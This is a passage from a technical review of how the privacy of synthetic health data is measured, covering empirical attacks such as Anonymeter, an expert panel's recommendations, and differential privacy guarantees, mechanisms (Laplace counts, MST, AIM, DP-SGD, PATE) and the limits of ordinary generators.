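where r_train and r_control are the success rates of the main and control attacks. Suppose the attacker is right about 90 of 100 training patients and 80 of 100 held-out patients. The 80 show what anyone could learn about people in general, so only the extra 10 count as leakage. Even a perfect attacker could have gained only 20 over the control, and the risk is therefore 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5.

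Anonymeter compares its main attack with a naive attack that guesses. If the main attack does no better, Anonymeter marks the result as invalid, because a weak attack could otherwise make the data look safe. On the Texas records generated with DP, only 24% of the singling-out attacks beat guessing, so the rest were invalid.

Giomi and colleagues tested the tool itself by replacing the synthetic data with real records of other people, mixed with a known share of training rows. The reported risk was about zero when they added no training rows and rose in proportion to the share they added. The exception was linkability on a census dataset with few columns, where the reported risk stayed at or below 20% even when they leaked a large share of the rows, because many people in the dataset had similar records.

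Attacking synthetic data to measure its privacy risk gives only a lower bound, because stronger attacks might reveal more. Anonymeter targets people chosen at random, usually with about 2,000 guesses per attack. This gives a stable average, but averages can hide a few badly exposed people, as Carlini and colleagues showed.

### What the experts agree on

Pilgram and colleagues tried to determine which measurements are trustworthy. They recruited 13 technical privacy specialists, mostly through the editorial board of one journal and the committees of one conference, and had them rate proposed statements anonymously from 1 to 5 in three rounds during 2024. After each round, the panellists saw how the group had voted. The panel agreed on ten of the eleven final statements.

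The panel agreed with the empirical camp that synthetic data needs testing. It recommended testing data generated with DP in the same way as any other synthetic data, unless ε is close to zero. But it advised against reporting similarity measures, which most vendors use, on their own. One of its reasons is that a synthetic row can resemble a patient in age and postcode but have a different diagnosis, so an attacker who trusts the resemblance learns something false.

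For attribute inference, the panel endorsed Giomi and colleagues' comparison with people outside the data, but it would call the risk unacceptable only if both the absolute success rate and the gap between the two groups are high. An attack on a diagnosis with an AUC of 0.4 for people in the data and 0.1 for people outside it has a large gap but does worse than random guessing. An attack with AUCs of 0.9 and 0.6 has the same gap and is a real disclosure.

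The panel also advised against assuming that the attacker knows every column, as testers often do to cover the worst case. In simulations by Pilgram and colleagues, the measured membership risk fell on average as the attacker used more columns, so this assumption can make data look safer than they are. Testers often attack only people they expect to be vulnerable, such as members of minorities. The panel recommended calculating the risk for everyone, because someone with a rare background may have a common illness. It warned that the usual test of membership attacks doesn't match the scenario used to explain them. In the HIV clinic example, membership reveals that someone has HIV, but the usual test draws all its targets from people with HIV, so the attacker already knows this.

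Plasencia Palacios and colleagues view similarity measures more favorably. They planted leaks of a known size and checked whether each measure responded. In one experiment, they trained a generator based on a language model until its error on unseen data was twice its lowest value. On the Texas records, a score based on DCR rose from about 0 to 0.48, and Anonymeter's singling-out risk rose from 0.03 to 0.67. Only 1.6% of rows were identical matches, so counting only exact copies would have missed the problem. The DCR calculation took a little over two minutes, and Anonymeter's inference attack took seven. They suggest choosing the faster and steadier measures, because the measures mostly rose together.

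Several of these researchers work for Aindo, which sells synthetic data. Their experiments also favour similarity measures, because the researchers tested copied rows and overtrained generators, which distances detect best, and only attackers without access to the generator. They concede that such measures are not designed to capture the danger to people with unique characteristics. *Synth-MIA* (2025) reports what it describes as the largest privacy experiment on synthetic tables so far. It favours a broad collection of membership attacks, but acknowledges that even these may miss a generator's greatest weakness. *FEST* (Niu, Huertas Celdran and colleagues, 2025) provides software that reports both kinds of measure.

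### What remains unsettled

Many researchers don't test for privacy risk at all. Plasencia Palacios and colleagues cite a review of 92 papers in which 78 dealt with synthetic data as a way to protect privacy, but only 39 used any method to assess that protection. In an interview for *Scoping the Landscape*, published by the European health data project SYNTHIA, researchers who had reviewed medical synthetic data said that some of the measures in use have no clear practical meaning. They recommended both simulating the strongest known attacks and using DP where possible.

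Researchers who do test have no agreed threshold for acceptable risk. The panel of Pilgram and colleagues remained uncertain about only one statement, a proposed threshold for membership risk, and they dropped their proposed thresholds for attribute inference for lack of evidence. Researchers therefore set their own. *Improving Clinical Validity in Synthetic Electronic Health Record Generation Using Best-of-N Sampling* describes privacy as "empirically verified" because membership attacks had an AUC of about 0.50. Its other target is a minimum DCR of at least 0, which every dataset meets because distances cannot be negative.

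The holdout comparison also needs people who are outside the data, and Snoke points out that there are none when an agency synthesises a whole population. England's cancer registry, the source of the Simulacrum, is a whole-population dataset of this kind. Holding some people back for a test doesn't solve the problem if the published version has to cover everyone. The agency must then decide as a matter of policy which inferences about people are acceptable.

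## What differential privacy guarantees, in numbers

Differential privacy (DP) limits the procedure that produces the synthetic table rather than testing the table itself, so it doesn't require a group of people outside the data. *Differential Privacy* (Nissim, Steinke and colleagues, 2018), a primer for non-technical readers, shows why the procedure matters. A school employee wants to publish the grade average of a "representative" ninth-grader, which is 3.5. If she got that number by taking the first student in alphabetical order, anyone who knows her method learns that student's exact average, and nobody could discover this by examining the number alone.

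### The definition

Take two versions of a hospital's table that differ in one patient's data. Researchers call them neighbouring datasets. A randomised procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here M is the whole process of fitting a generator and sampling from it, and M(D) is the synthetic table it produces when the hospital runs it on D. S is a set of possible tables, for example all those containing a patient over 100, and Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the probability that the synthetic table is in that set. The number e is about 2.718, and the hospital chooses ε and δ. *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2017), the journal version of the 2006 paper that introduced differential privacy, uses the stricter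 form in which δ is zero.

Suppose ε is 1 and δ is 0, and the synthetic table would have a 1% probability of containing a patient over 100 if the hospital left out Mrs Jones's record. If the hospital includes her record, the probability is at most 2.7%, even if she is the only real patient over 100. The guarantee also holds with D and D′ swapped, so the probability with her record is at least 0.37%.

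An exact statistic can't meet this standard. If a hospital publishes the exact number of its patients with diabetes, adding one woman with diabetes changes the count from 412 to 413. The probability of publishing 413 is 1 if her record is included and 0 if it isn't, and no multiple of 0 reaches 1. So the procedure has to be random. Nissim and colleagues explain that setting both ε and δ to zero would make the output useless, because it could not depend on any patient's data.

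The allowance δ covers rare outputs for which the ε limit fails, and it has to be tiny. A hospital with 1,000 patients could publish the complete record of one patient chosen at random and satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/1,000, because each patient has only that chance of being chosen. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of private synthetic data, gives 1/n^1.1 as a typical choice of δ for n people. For 1,000 patients this is about 1 in 2,000, which would still let the hospital publish a random patient's record with probability one half, so small datasets need a much smaller δ.

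The hospital must also decide what counts as one patient's data, which researchers call the privacy unit. If the table has one row per admission and the hospital protects single rows at ε = 1, a patient with ten admissions is protected only at ε = 10. The same arithmetic applies to facts that appear in several people's data. In an example from Ponomareva and colleagues, several relatives discuss one family member's illness, and the protection for that fact weakens with each relative who discusses it.

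The definition of neighbouring datasets can change ε by a factor of two. Two datasets may count as neighbours if one has an extra patient, or if one patient has been replaced by another. Replacing a patient amounts to removing one and adding another, so a procedure with ε = 1 under the first definition may have ε = 2 under the second. Two vendors who both advertise ε = 1 may therefore offer different protection.

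### What ε allows an attacker

The definition turns into a limit on membership inference with almost no work. An attacker wants to know whether Mrs Jones was a patient, so he studies the synthetic table and answers yes or no. Let S be the set of tables that lead him to answer yes. The probability of such a table when her record is absent is his false positive rate, and the probability when it is present is his true positive rate. The inequality then reads

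true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

The limit doesn't depend on how the attacker reaches his answer, so it covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. It holds for every patient, including those testers would never have thought to attack, even if the attacker knows every other patient's record.

Applying the definition to the tables that lead him to answer no gives a second limit:

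1 − false positive rate ≤ e^ε × (1 − true positive rate) + δ.

Suppose δ is small enough to ignore, and an attacker initially thinks a person's record is as likely to be in the training data as not. Differential privacy limits his true positive rate to e^ε times his false positive rate, and his true negative rate to e^ε times his false negative rate. His accuracy, a, is the average of his true positive and true negative rates, so averaging the two limits gives a ≤ e^ε × (1 − a). He is therefore right at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε) of the time.

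| ε | e^ε | Highest accuracy from even odds | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives | Highest belief, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| 2.51 | 12.3 | 92.5% | 12.3% | 11.1% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | over 99.99% | 99.6% |

The last column starts with an attacker who thinks there is a 1% chance that Mrs Jones has some condition, which means odds of 1 to 99. DP again limits the change in these odds to a factor of e^ε. With ε = 1 they can rise to 2.72 to 99, or 2.7%, and with ε = 10 to 22,026 to 99, which is close to certainty. Because the belief concerns a value in her record rather than whether she is in the data, ε has to be defined for replacing one patient's data with another's. If the hospital measured ε only for adding or removing a patient, it may have to double the figure before using this column.

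Differential privacy limits the share of members an attacker can identify. With ε = 1, an attacker who flags 1% of non-members can find at most 2.7% of members, which is reassuring. With ε = 10, the guarantee would allow the attacker to find almost all members. Actual attacks may not reach these limits, but the guarantee alone doesn't rule out attacks that do.

In the clinic example, suppose the town has 1,000 patients and 100,000 other people, and a blackmailer's attack wrongly flags 0.1% of the others, or 100 people, as patients. If the clinic used ε = 1, the attack can correctly flag at most 0.27% of the patients, or about three. At most about one flag in 38 would then be correct, compared with one in 101 if he picked names at random.

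The starting belief in these calculations is what the attacker would think after seeing a release made without Mrs Jones's record, not what he thought before the release. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), which applies these ideas to the 2020 US Census, calls this a comparison of posterior with posterior, since both beliefs come after a release.

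Nissim and colleagues give an example in dollars. Gertrude, who is 65, holds a $100,000 life insurance policy and pays $1,000 a year because people like her have a 1% chance of dying within the year. A medical study finds that coffee drinkers have more strokes, and her insurer, knowing that she drinks coffee, raises its estimate to 2% and her premium to $2,000. She would pay this increase whether or not she took part in the study. If she does take part, the researchers' tests show that she has a 50% chance of dying of a stroke, which would cost her more than $50,000 a year if the insurer found out. But if the researchers publish only results with ε = 0.01, the insurer's estimate can rise from 2% to at most 2.02%, so taking part adds no more than $20 to her premium.

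### Repeated releases and unlimited sampling

Each further release from the same data weakens the limit. If the hospital publishes a synthetic table every month for a year, each time fitting a new generator to the same patients with ε = 1, an attacker can combine all twelve tables. The factors multiply, so the limit for the year is e^12, or about 163,000, and ε is 12. The maximum accuracy of an attacker who starts from even odds rises from 73.1% to 99.9994%. To keep the whole year at ε = 1, the hospital could give each table an ε of 1/12, which would require about twelve times as much noise.

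Adding up the values of ε is the simplest rule, and for long series of small releases it is too pessimistic. Ponomareva and colleagues quote a sharper one. If a hospital repeats a procedure k times and accepts an extra allowance δ′, the total is

√(2k × ln(1/δ′)) × ε + k × ε × (e^ε − 1).

For 100 releases with ε = 0.1 each and δ′ of 1 in 100,000, the advanced composition theorem gives a total ε of 5.85, compared with 10 from simple addition. For the twelve monthly tables, with ε = 1 each, it gives 37, so the simple sum of 12 is the better bound. If no patient appeared in more than one monthly table, each patient would have the protection of a single release, ε = 1.

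Privacy loss accumulates whatever method the hospital uses. In the standard textbook, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) state as a general law that overly accurate answers to too many questions destroy privacy. DP differs in giving a figure for the total loss. A hospital whose twelve monthly tables each passed a similarity test would still not know how much the tables reveal together.

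Drawing more rows from the same generator, on the other hand, adds nothing to ε. Once the hospital has fitted a generator with DP, anything that someone does with it, without going back to the real data, stays within the same limit, because the limit already covers whatever an attacker could do with the fitted generator. So the hospital can sample a million rows, correct impossible values, train a diagnostic model on the rows and publish the model too. This makes DP well suited to services that answer unlimited requests.

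The condition that nobody goes back to the real data is easy to break by accident. Ganev and De Cristofaro point out that retraining or fine-tuning on the sensitive data uses up more ε. They also note that vendors show customers similarity scores for every synthetic table, calculated from the training data. The generator's ε doesn't cover these scores, which release further information about the patients, or a filter that deletes synthetic rows matching real patients.

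### Limits on inference and reconstruction

Most patients worry more about someone learning their diagnosis than about someone learning that a generator was trained on their record. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025) show in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* that one formula gives an upper limit on the risk of singling out, attribute inference and reconstruction.

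Suppose a strong attacker knows how the procedure works and has every record except Mrs Jones's. He also has some idea of what her record might contain, and without the release his best guess would be right with probability b. If the hospital leaves her record out, the release contains nothing that depends on her, so his chance of guessing right is still at most b. Putting her record in changes one person's data, and DP limits how much this can raise the probability of any event, including a correct guess. His success rate is therefore no higher than the true positive rate that the best membership attack could reach at a false positive rate of b.

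The table above therefore applies to the other attacks too. If an attacker would guess a person's hidden diagnosis correctly 1% of the time without the release, the release can raise that to at most 2.7% when ε is 1. The same limit applies to rebuilding the person's whole row, or writing a description that fits only them, if the attacker's chance of success without the release was also 1%.

Kulynych and colleagues also make the ceiling more precise. The same noise might satisfy the definition with ε = 3 and a very small δ, and also with ε = 1 and a larger δ, and each pair gives its own limit on the attacker. Taking the tightest limit at every false positive rate produces a curve, known as f-DP, that describes the protection more accurately than any single pair.

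The difference can be large. For the state-level tables of the 2020 US Census, where ε is 10.6 at a δ of 1 in 10 billion, the standard conversion from ε puts the maximum rise in an attacker's success rate above 99 percentage points. A more careful conversion from earlier research gives 73 points, and the curve gives 52. In SYNTHIA's interview *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, two members of the team describe a setting where the usual method put the maximum risk at 99% and theirs put it at 26%.

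This answers part of MOSTLY AI's complaint that a factor of 22,026 or 485 million is no guarantee. Only very rare outputs can reach such a factor, if any do, and an attacker who sees a typical output learns much less. But a rise of 52 points is still not reassuring, because it could take an attacker's chance of guessing right from 24% to 76%.

A more accurate ceiling lets an organisation add less noise for the same maximum risk. In one experiment, the team trained GPT-2, a small language model, to classify texts as positive or negative, and capped the rise in an attacker's chance of reconstructing a record at 15 percentage points. With the curve, they needed about 20% less noise than with the earlier method, and accuracy rose from 52%, barely better than guessing, to 70%.

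The hospital can calculate the risk for a particular attacker or for the worst case. Kulynych and colleagues contrast a marketer, who guesses a patient's HIV status from the share of the population that has the virus, with a journalist, who first looks up the patient's age, sex and neighbourhood. The starting chance, b, is higher for the journalist. The researchers warn that an organisation could make its risk look small by assuming an attacker who knows very little. The worst-case rise is the largest over all values of b, so it doesn't depend on how much the organisation assumes the attacker knows.

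### Making counts private

DP does not specify how to build a generator. The simplest way to build one that satisfies DP is to add noise to counts. Suppose a hospital records whether each of its 1,000 patients smokes. Replacing one patient with another can lower one count by 1 and raise the other by 1, and this total change of 2 is called the sensitivity. Dwork and colleagues proved that the counts satisfy DP with δ = 0 if the hospital adds noise to each from a Laplace distribution whose scale is the sensitivity divided by ε, which here is 2/ε.

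The density of the Laplace distribution at y is proportional to e^(−|y| / scale). With a scale of 2/ε, shifting a count by 1 changes the probability of any published value by a factor of at most e^(ε/2). Two counts shift, so the combined factor is at most e^(ε/2) × e^(ε/2) = e^ε, the limit in the definition.

With ε = 1 the scale is 2, and the result might look like this.

| Smoking status | Real count | Noise | Noisy count | Share used for sampling |
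|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 540 | +1.3 | 541.3 | 54.3% |
| Former | 250 | −2.6 | 247.4 | 24.8% |
| Current | 207 | +0.4 | 207.4 | 20.8% |
| Not recorded | 3 | −1.9 | 1.1 | 0.1% |

The hospital divides each noisy count by the total, 997.2, and draws as many synthetic patients as it likes from the resulting shares. Both steps use only the noisy counts, so they don't affect ε. The categories must come from a source other than the patients' data, such as the form that staff fill in, because a list of the values that occur in the data would reveal a value that only one patient has.

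About 95% of the noise values lie within 6 of zero, which is a small error for the 540 patients who never smoked but a large one for the three whose status is missing. With ε = 0.1, the scale would be 20 and the error would usually be at most 60. Counts of large groups would still be recognisable, but counts of a few dozen would not.

### Choosing which counts to measure

Drawing each column separately would produce records of children with dementia and pregnant men, so the generator also needs counts for combinations of columns. A table with 20 columns has 190 pairs. If the hospital split ε = 1 evenly among them, under the simple adding rule each pair would get ε = 1/190 and noise of scale 380, which is too much when there are only 1,000 patients. Good methods measure fewer combinations and choose them carefully.

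MST, one of the best-known methods, is named after the maximum spanning tree it builds from the columns. According to Cormode et al. and Ponomareva et al., it works roughly as follows.

1. It spends part of ε on finding out, with noise, how strongly the columns in each pair depend on each other.
2. It links all 20 columns with 19 connections, without loops, and picks the connections so that their total strength is as great as possible.
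3. It counts every combination of values in each linked pair, such as current smokers with lung disease, and adds noise. It then does the same for some sets of three columns that are close together in the tree.
4. It looks for a single probability distribution that agrees with the noisy counts as well as possible, and draws synthetic patients from it.

The search in step 4 is necessary because noisy counts contradict each other. One table may imply 207 current smokers and another 211. Many generators use an algorithm called Private-PGM for this search. It uses only the noisy counts, so it can be arbitrarily elaborate without weakening the privacy guarantee.

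AIM, a later method, suits a hospital that knows what researchers want to study. The hospital lists the combinations of columns that matter and gives each a weight. AIM starts with a crude model that treats the columns as unrelated, then updates it in rounds. In each round, it scores every combination by taking the gap between the model's counts and the real ones, subtracting the error that noise alone would cause if it measured that combination, and multiplying the result by the weight. It then picks a combination at random, strongly favoring high scores, because always picking the highest would reveal something about the patients. It measures that combination with noise and refits the model. If a round brings no improvement, AIM uses more of ε on each later round, and it stops when ε is used up.

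Both methods reproduce only what they measure. Suppose the tree connects smoking with age and age with lung disease, but not smoking with lung disease. The synthetic patients will then show only the part of the link between smoking and lung disease that age explains, so a researcher who used them to study the harm of smoking would badly underestimate it.

Dwork and colleagues proved that, whatever the method, a single release with DP can't give useful answers to every simple counting question unless the number of people grows exponentially with the amount of information about each person. In practice, then, no generator with DP can produce a synthetic version of a table with many columns that is accurate for every analysis.

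### Training neural networks privately

Neural generators learn in many small steps. Each step uses a batch of records to compute the gradient, a list of numbers showing how to adjust each parameter to reduce the error on those records. A very unusual patient's record can have a very large gradient and pull the parameters towards fitting that record.

DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) changes each training step in two ways. It calculates a separate gradient for each patient in the batch and shortens any longer than a fixed limit C. If C is 1, a gradient of length 8 keeps its direction but shrinks to length 1, so the unusual patient has no more influence than many others. DP-SGD then adds the gradients together, adds random noise in proportion to C, and divides by the batch size before adjusting the parameters. Like the sensitivity of 2 in the smoking column, C limits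 how much one person can change the sum, so the designers know how much noise will hide that change.

Every training step uses the real data, and there can be thousands of steps, so the total ε matters more than the ε of any one step. Choosing each batch at random lowers the total. If each batch contains 1% of the patients, a given patient plays no part in about 99% of the steps, and an attacker doesn't know which ones. Software packages track the total with methods that give a much tighter bound than adding up the ε of every step.

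The limit applies to the trained network's parameters as well as its output. The hospital could publish the model itself, and an attacker with white-box access would face the same limit as one who had only a synthetic table. In a GAN, only the network that compares real rows with generated ones needs noise in its training, because the other network never processes real patient records.

Training with differential privacy requires heavy computation and data from many people. Ponomareva and colleagues say that fine-tuning a large language model this way typically takes at least tens of thousands of privacy units. That is feasible if the unit is a patient, but not if a group of hospitals wants to protect each hospital's data as a whole.

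Ganev and De Cristofaro name PATE (private aggregation of teacher ensembles) as another way to train a private generator. In the version for GANs, the hospital might divide 1,000 patients into 20 groups of 50 and train a separate network, called a teacher, on each group to tell real patients from generated ones. When the generator produces a row, each teacher votes on whether it looks real, and the hospital adds noise to the two vote counts before taking the majority. Each patient belongs to only one group, so replacing her can change only one vote, which moves both counts by 1, as in the smoking column. Another network, the student, learns from the noisy results, and the generator trains against the student. Each vote uses up a little more ε, which limits how many rows the teachers can label for the student.

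### Using a public model without training it

A hospital with few patients or little computing power can instead use someone else's model, already trained on other data, such as a commercial image generator, without training it on the private records. Ponomareva and colleagues discuss such methods under the name Private Evolution.

Suppose a hospital wants synthetic chest X-rays. It asks the public model for 1,000 X-rays. Software on the hospital's own computers finds the generated image that each real X-ray most resembles and gives that image one vote. The hospital adds noise to the vote counts, keeps the images with the most votes, asks the public model for variations on them, and holds another vote. After several rounds, the generated images look more like the hospital's.

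The real X-rays influence the result only through the noisy counts, and a patient with one X-ray has one vote in each round. The company that runs the public model never receives a real image. ε depends on the noise and the number of rounds, not on the size of the public model, whereas DP-SGD has to add noise to every parameter it trains.

The method can't improve the public model, though, so if the model can't draw a convincing X-ray of a rare bone disease, voting won't produce one. The guarantee given by ε also covers only the hospital's patients. The public model may have memorised pictures of other people that its makers collected from the internet, and the hospital's synthetic images could reproduce them without violating the patients' privacy guarantee.

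### What the guarantee leaves out

DP doesn't keep facts about the population secret. In 2021 a group of researchers predicted the ethnicity of 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from names and addresses. Their predictions were about as accurate with DP-protected census data as with the 2010 census data, and they concluded that the DP system might not protect everyone. Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues (2021) replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* that the predictions rest on how common each surname is in each ethnic group and who lives in each area. These patterns don't depend on any one person's census form, and a voter who moved across the country might get a different prediction.

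The reply is right about what DP promises, and the result also suggests that the census data remained useful. Voters may still dislike strangers guessing their ethnicity, but noise that hides individuals will not prevent those guesses.

DP also does not protect the real table stored on the hospital's computers. Whoever holds the data has to run the procedure honestly, and the software has to do what the proof assumes.

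A procedure can satisfy the definition with any ε, even 1,000, at which the ceiling on an attacker's success is indistinguishable from 100%. Nissim and colleagues suggested in 2018 that ε should be between about 1/1,000 and 1. Ponomareva and colleagues call values below 1 strong and values below 10 reasonable, and the two researchers whom SYNTHIA interviewed say that people often use 5 to 10 to keep the data useful. At ε = 1, the definition alone gives a patient real protection against an attacker who knows everything else. At ε = 10, her protection depends mostly on attackers falling well short of the ceiling, and evidence has to show that they do, much as it does for a generator without DP.

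The label "differentially private" means little without the numbers. NIST, the US agency for technical standards, finalised guidelines in 2025 for judging such claims, and gives the example of a vendor who promises that its DP software makes it impossible to re-identify anyone. No finite amount of noise can justify that promise. A buyer can judge a more modest promise if the vendor states ε and δ, how many releases from the same data those values cover, the privacy unit, and whether neighbouring datasets differ by a missing or a replaced person.

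## Whether the randomness of generation amounts to a guarantee

Ordinary generation often does not satisfy differential privacy (DP) for any useful ε, even though generators sample at random and DP also relies on randomness.

Suppose only one of a hospital's 1,000 patients, Mrs Jones, has a certain rare diagnosis. The hospital's generator records the exact frequency of every diagnosis and draws 1,000 synthetic rows from those frequencies. Each row has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying the rare diagnosis, so the chance that it appears somewhere in the table is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. If a patient with a common diagnosis had taken Mrs Jones's place, the rare diagnosis would have a frequency of zero and could never appear.

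Let S be the set of tables that contain the rare diagnosis. The DP inequality then reads

0.63 ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ.

However large ε is, e^ε multiplies a probability of zero, so δ must be at least 0.63. A tolerable δ for 1,000 patients is far below 1 in 1,000. Publishing only 100 rows lowers the minimum δ to 0.095, which is still far too high, and publishing 10,000 rows raises it to 0.9999.

An attacker who knows that no other patient has the diagnosis can conclude that Mrs Jones has it whenever it appears in the synthetic table. He detects 63% of the cases in which she has it, with no false positives. If the diagnosis does not appear, his belief that she has it falls from 50% to 27%. An attacker who knew less about the other patients would learn only that somebody at the hospital has the diagnosis.

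Sampling hides patients who resemble many others. If 300 patients have diabetes, replacing one of them lowers the expected number of diabetic rows from 300 to 299, while chance alone typically changes that number by about 14. Zhao and colleagues describe this as redistributing risk instead of eliminating it, because rare patients still stand out.

The hospital could delete every diagnosis that fewer than ten patients share, as some of the releases described earlier do in some form. This protects Mrs Jones, but a diagnosis with exactly ten patients would appear with probability 1 − 0.99^1000, or 99.996%, and would never appear if one of the ten were replaced by a patient without it. The required δ is therefore higher than before. An attacker can exploit this only if he knows about the other nine patients, which is much harder than the original attack, so the rule probably helps in practice,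 but it doesn't give the hospital a bound.

### Why the table alone can't settle the question

Imagine a second hospital with the same patients and a column of a few dozen possible diagnoses. It adds Laplace noise of scale 2 to each count, as in the smoking example, sets negative results to zero, and then draws 1,000 synthetic rows. This satisfies DP with ε = 1. The rare diagnosis now appears about 52% of the time if Mrs Jones has it and about 33% of the time if nobody does.

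Both hospitals might publish the same table, with one row containing the rare diagnosis. At the first hospital, that row proves that a patient has it. At the second, it raises an attacker's belief from 50% to 61%, and nothing else in the table could raise it above 73%. Nobody can tell the two cases apart by inspecting the table, because privacy in this sense is a property of the procedure and depends on what else the procedure might have published. Ganev and De Cristofaro apply the same reasoning to the GDPR, and argue that anyone judging a claim of anonymity should examine the generative model and the attacks it allows, not a single dataset.

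### What ordinary neural generators guarantee

A neural network does not store exact frequencies, and it may generate combinations of values that nobody has. This might give some protection, and Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2022), in *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples*, calculated how much for GANs trained without DP. They assumed that the network that scores rows has bounded outputs, changes smoothly with its parameters and is flexible enough to represent the differences between possible generators. They also assumed that training ends close to the best possible generator.

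Under these assumptions, n synthetic rows from a GAN trained on m records satisfy DP with a δ proportional to n/m. The researchers point out that this is weak, since publishing n real records picked at random also gives a δ of n/m. If a hospital generates as many rows as it has patients, n/m is 1 and the guarantee provides no protection. They also prove that no better rate is possible for a single row and a very small ε, and they recommend adding methods such as DP-SGD.

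Lin and colleagues report a more encouraging result for membership inference. Even if the attacker can draw unlimited rows, the gap between the attack's true and false positive rates shrinks at least as fast as m^(−1/4), where m is the number of training records. Training on 16 times as many records therefore halves the upper bound on the gap. But the gap is an average over all the training records, so one fully exposed patient among 1,000 barely changes it.

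For diffusion models that generate categorical data, Wei, Kreačić and colleagues (2023) derived a δ of the same order in *On the Inherent Privacy Properties of Discrete Denoising Diffusion Models*, assuming the network has learned its task well. They also tracked how leakage grows as the model turns noise into a finished row. For one generated row and 1,000 training records, δ rises from the order of one in a million at the start to one in a thousand at the end, with most of the increase in the last few steps. Their guarantee applies to a particular patient in a particular dataset, so the figures depend on private data and the hospital should keep them confidential.

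### Drawing the model at random

Some kinds of generation satisfy DP without any extra noise. A Bayesian statistician can draw a model at random instead of choosing the best-fitting one. Each candidate's chance of being drawn is its posterior probability, which depends on how well it explains the data.

Wang, Fienberg and Smola (2015), in *Privacy for Free*, proved that a single draw of this kind satisfies DP with ε = 4B and δ = 0, where B is the largest absolute value allowed for the logarithm of the probability that any permitted model gives to any possible record. Replacing Mrs Jones's record changes the probability each model gives the data by a factor of at most e^(2B). It also changes the total used to make the models' probabilities add up to 1, by at most another e^(2B), so the chance of drawing any given model changes by a factor of at most e^(4B). The hospital can then generate as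 many rows as it likes from the chosen model under the same guarantee.

This condition rules out the exact-frequency generator. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so B is finite only if every permitted model gives every possible diagnosis a nonzero probability, including the rare diagnosis when nobody has it.

The resulting ε can be large. If a dataset has a single yes-or-no column for smoking and the permitted models put the share of smokers anywhere between 1% and 99%, B is 4.6 and ε is 18.4. A sharper version in *On the Theory and Practice of Privacy-Preserving Bayesian Data Analysis* (2016) uses the largest gap between the log-probabilities of two records under the same model. It gives an ε of 9.2, which is still a weak guarantee.

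The hospital can reach ε = 1 without adding extra noise by reducing the weight of the data, but its estimates become less accurate. Under Wang and colleagues' rule, it would multiply each patient's contribution by 1/18.4, so that 1,000 patients count as about 54. The variance of the estimated share is then about 19 times the best achievable. If 20% of patients smoke, the typical error rises from 1.3 percentage points to 5.6, whereas Laplace noise with the same ε would add a typical error of only 0.3 points.

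Whole rows are much harder because a table with 20 columns of ten possible values each has 10^20 possible rows, so every model must give at least one row a probability of 10^−20 or less. That makes B at least 46 and ε at least 184 before any reweighting. No one can draw exactly from the posterior distribution of a large neural network, either. *Tractable MCMC for Private Learning with Pure and Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2023) replaces the limit B with a limit on how fast the fit changes as the parameters change, but its method still has to weaken the data's influence to reach a chosen ε.

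*Bayesian Differential Privacy through Posterior Sampling* (2013) found that further draws weaken the guarantee. This affects Rubin's original method, because each of its published tables comes from a separate draw.

### Rubin's method as a noise mechanism

Neunhoeffer, Latner and Drechsler, in *On the Formal Privacy Guarantees of Synthetic Data*, calculated what Rubin-style generators guarantee in the simplest case, a single column of numbers whose spread is public. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 blood test results, scaled to a standard deviation of 1, and replaces any value beyond ±4 with the nearest limit. The generator averages these values and draws each synthetic value from a normal distribution centred on that average. Each synthetic value is therefore the real average plus random noise, which is also how a standard DP method publishes an average.

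They express the result in zero-concentrated DP (zCDP), a variant of DP suited to normally distributed noise. It describes the privacy loss with one number, ρ (rho), which adds up across releases. For one release, ρ is the square of the largest change one person can cause, divided by twice the variance of the noise. A patient can move the average by at most 8/1,000, so one synthetic value has a ρ of 0.008² ÷ 2 = 0.000032.

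A guarantee of ρ under zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) converts to ordinary (ε, δ)-differential privacy with ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ)). With δ at one in a million, ε is about ρ + 7.43√ρ.

| Synthetic values published | ρ | ε |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 1.4 |
| 15,625 | 0.5 | 5.8 |

This is a real guarantee, though nobody designed the generator with DP in mind. Rubin's own version gives a stronger one. The statistician first draws a new average at random from a narrow distribution around the real one, then generates all the synthetic values using that new average. The first draw has a ρ of 0.032, and generating values from it adds nothing to ρ, so the hospital could publish a million values with an ε of 1.4. (Neunhoeffer and colleagues print a far larger figure for this case because their formula multiplies by the number of patients where it should divide.) Five tables, each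 with its own draw of the average, would together have a ρ of 0.16 and an ε of 3.1.

The guarantee holds even if the real values are not normally distributed. But it requires the limits at ±4, since without them one extreme value could move the average by any amount. It also requires the spread to be public, and most generators estimate the spread from the data. In that case, ρ also depends on the data, and publishing it would reveal something about the patients. If every patient had the same value, the estimated spread would be zero, every synthetic value would be an exact copy, and ρ would be infinite. The researchers expect the problem to be much harder with several columns and an unknown spread, and they leave open whether more flexible generators can satisfy any formal guarantee.

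Diffusion models add fresh noise at every step of generation, and researchers have recently tried to derive a privacy guarantee for images from this randomness. In *Privacy Accounting for Empirical Denoisers*, Cheng, Kim and Park (2026) could not calculate how much one training image affects a trained network, so they replaced the network with a weighted average of the private images and capped each image's contribution. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small photographs, producing one recognisable image this way had an ε of about 200. At an ε of about 1, the result was indistinguishable from noise.

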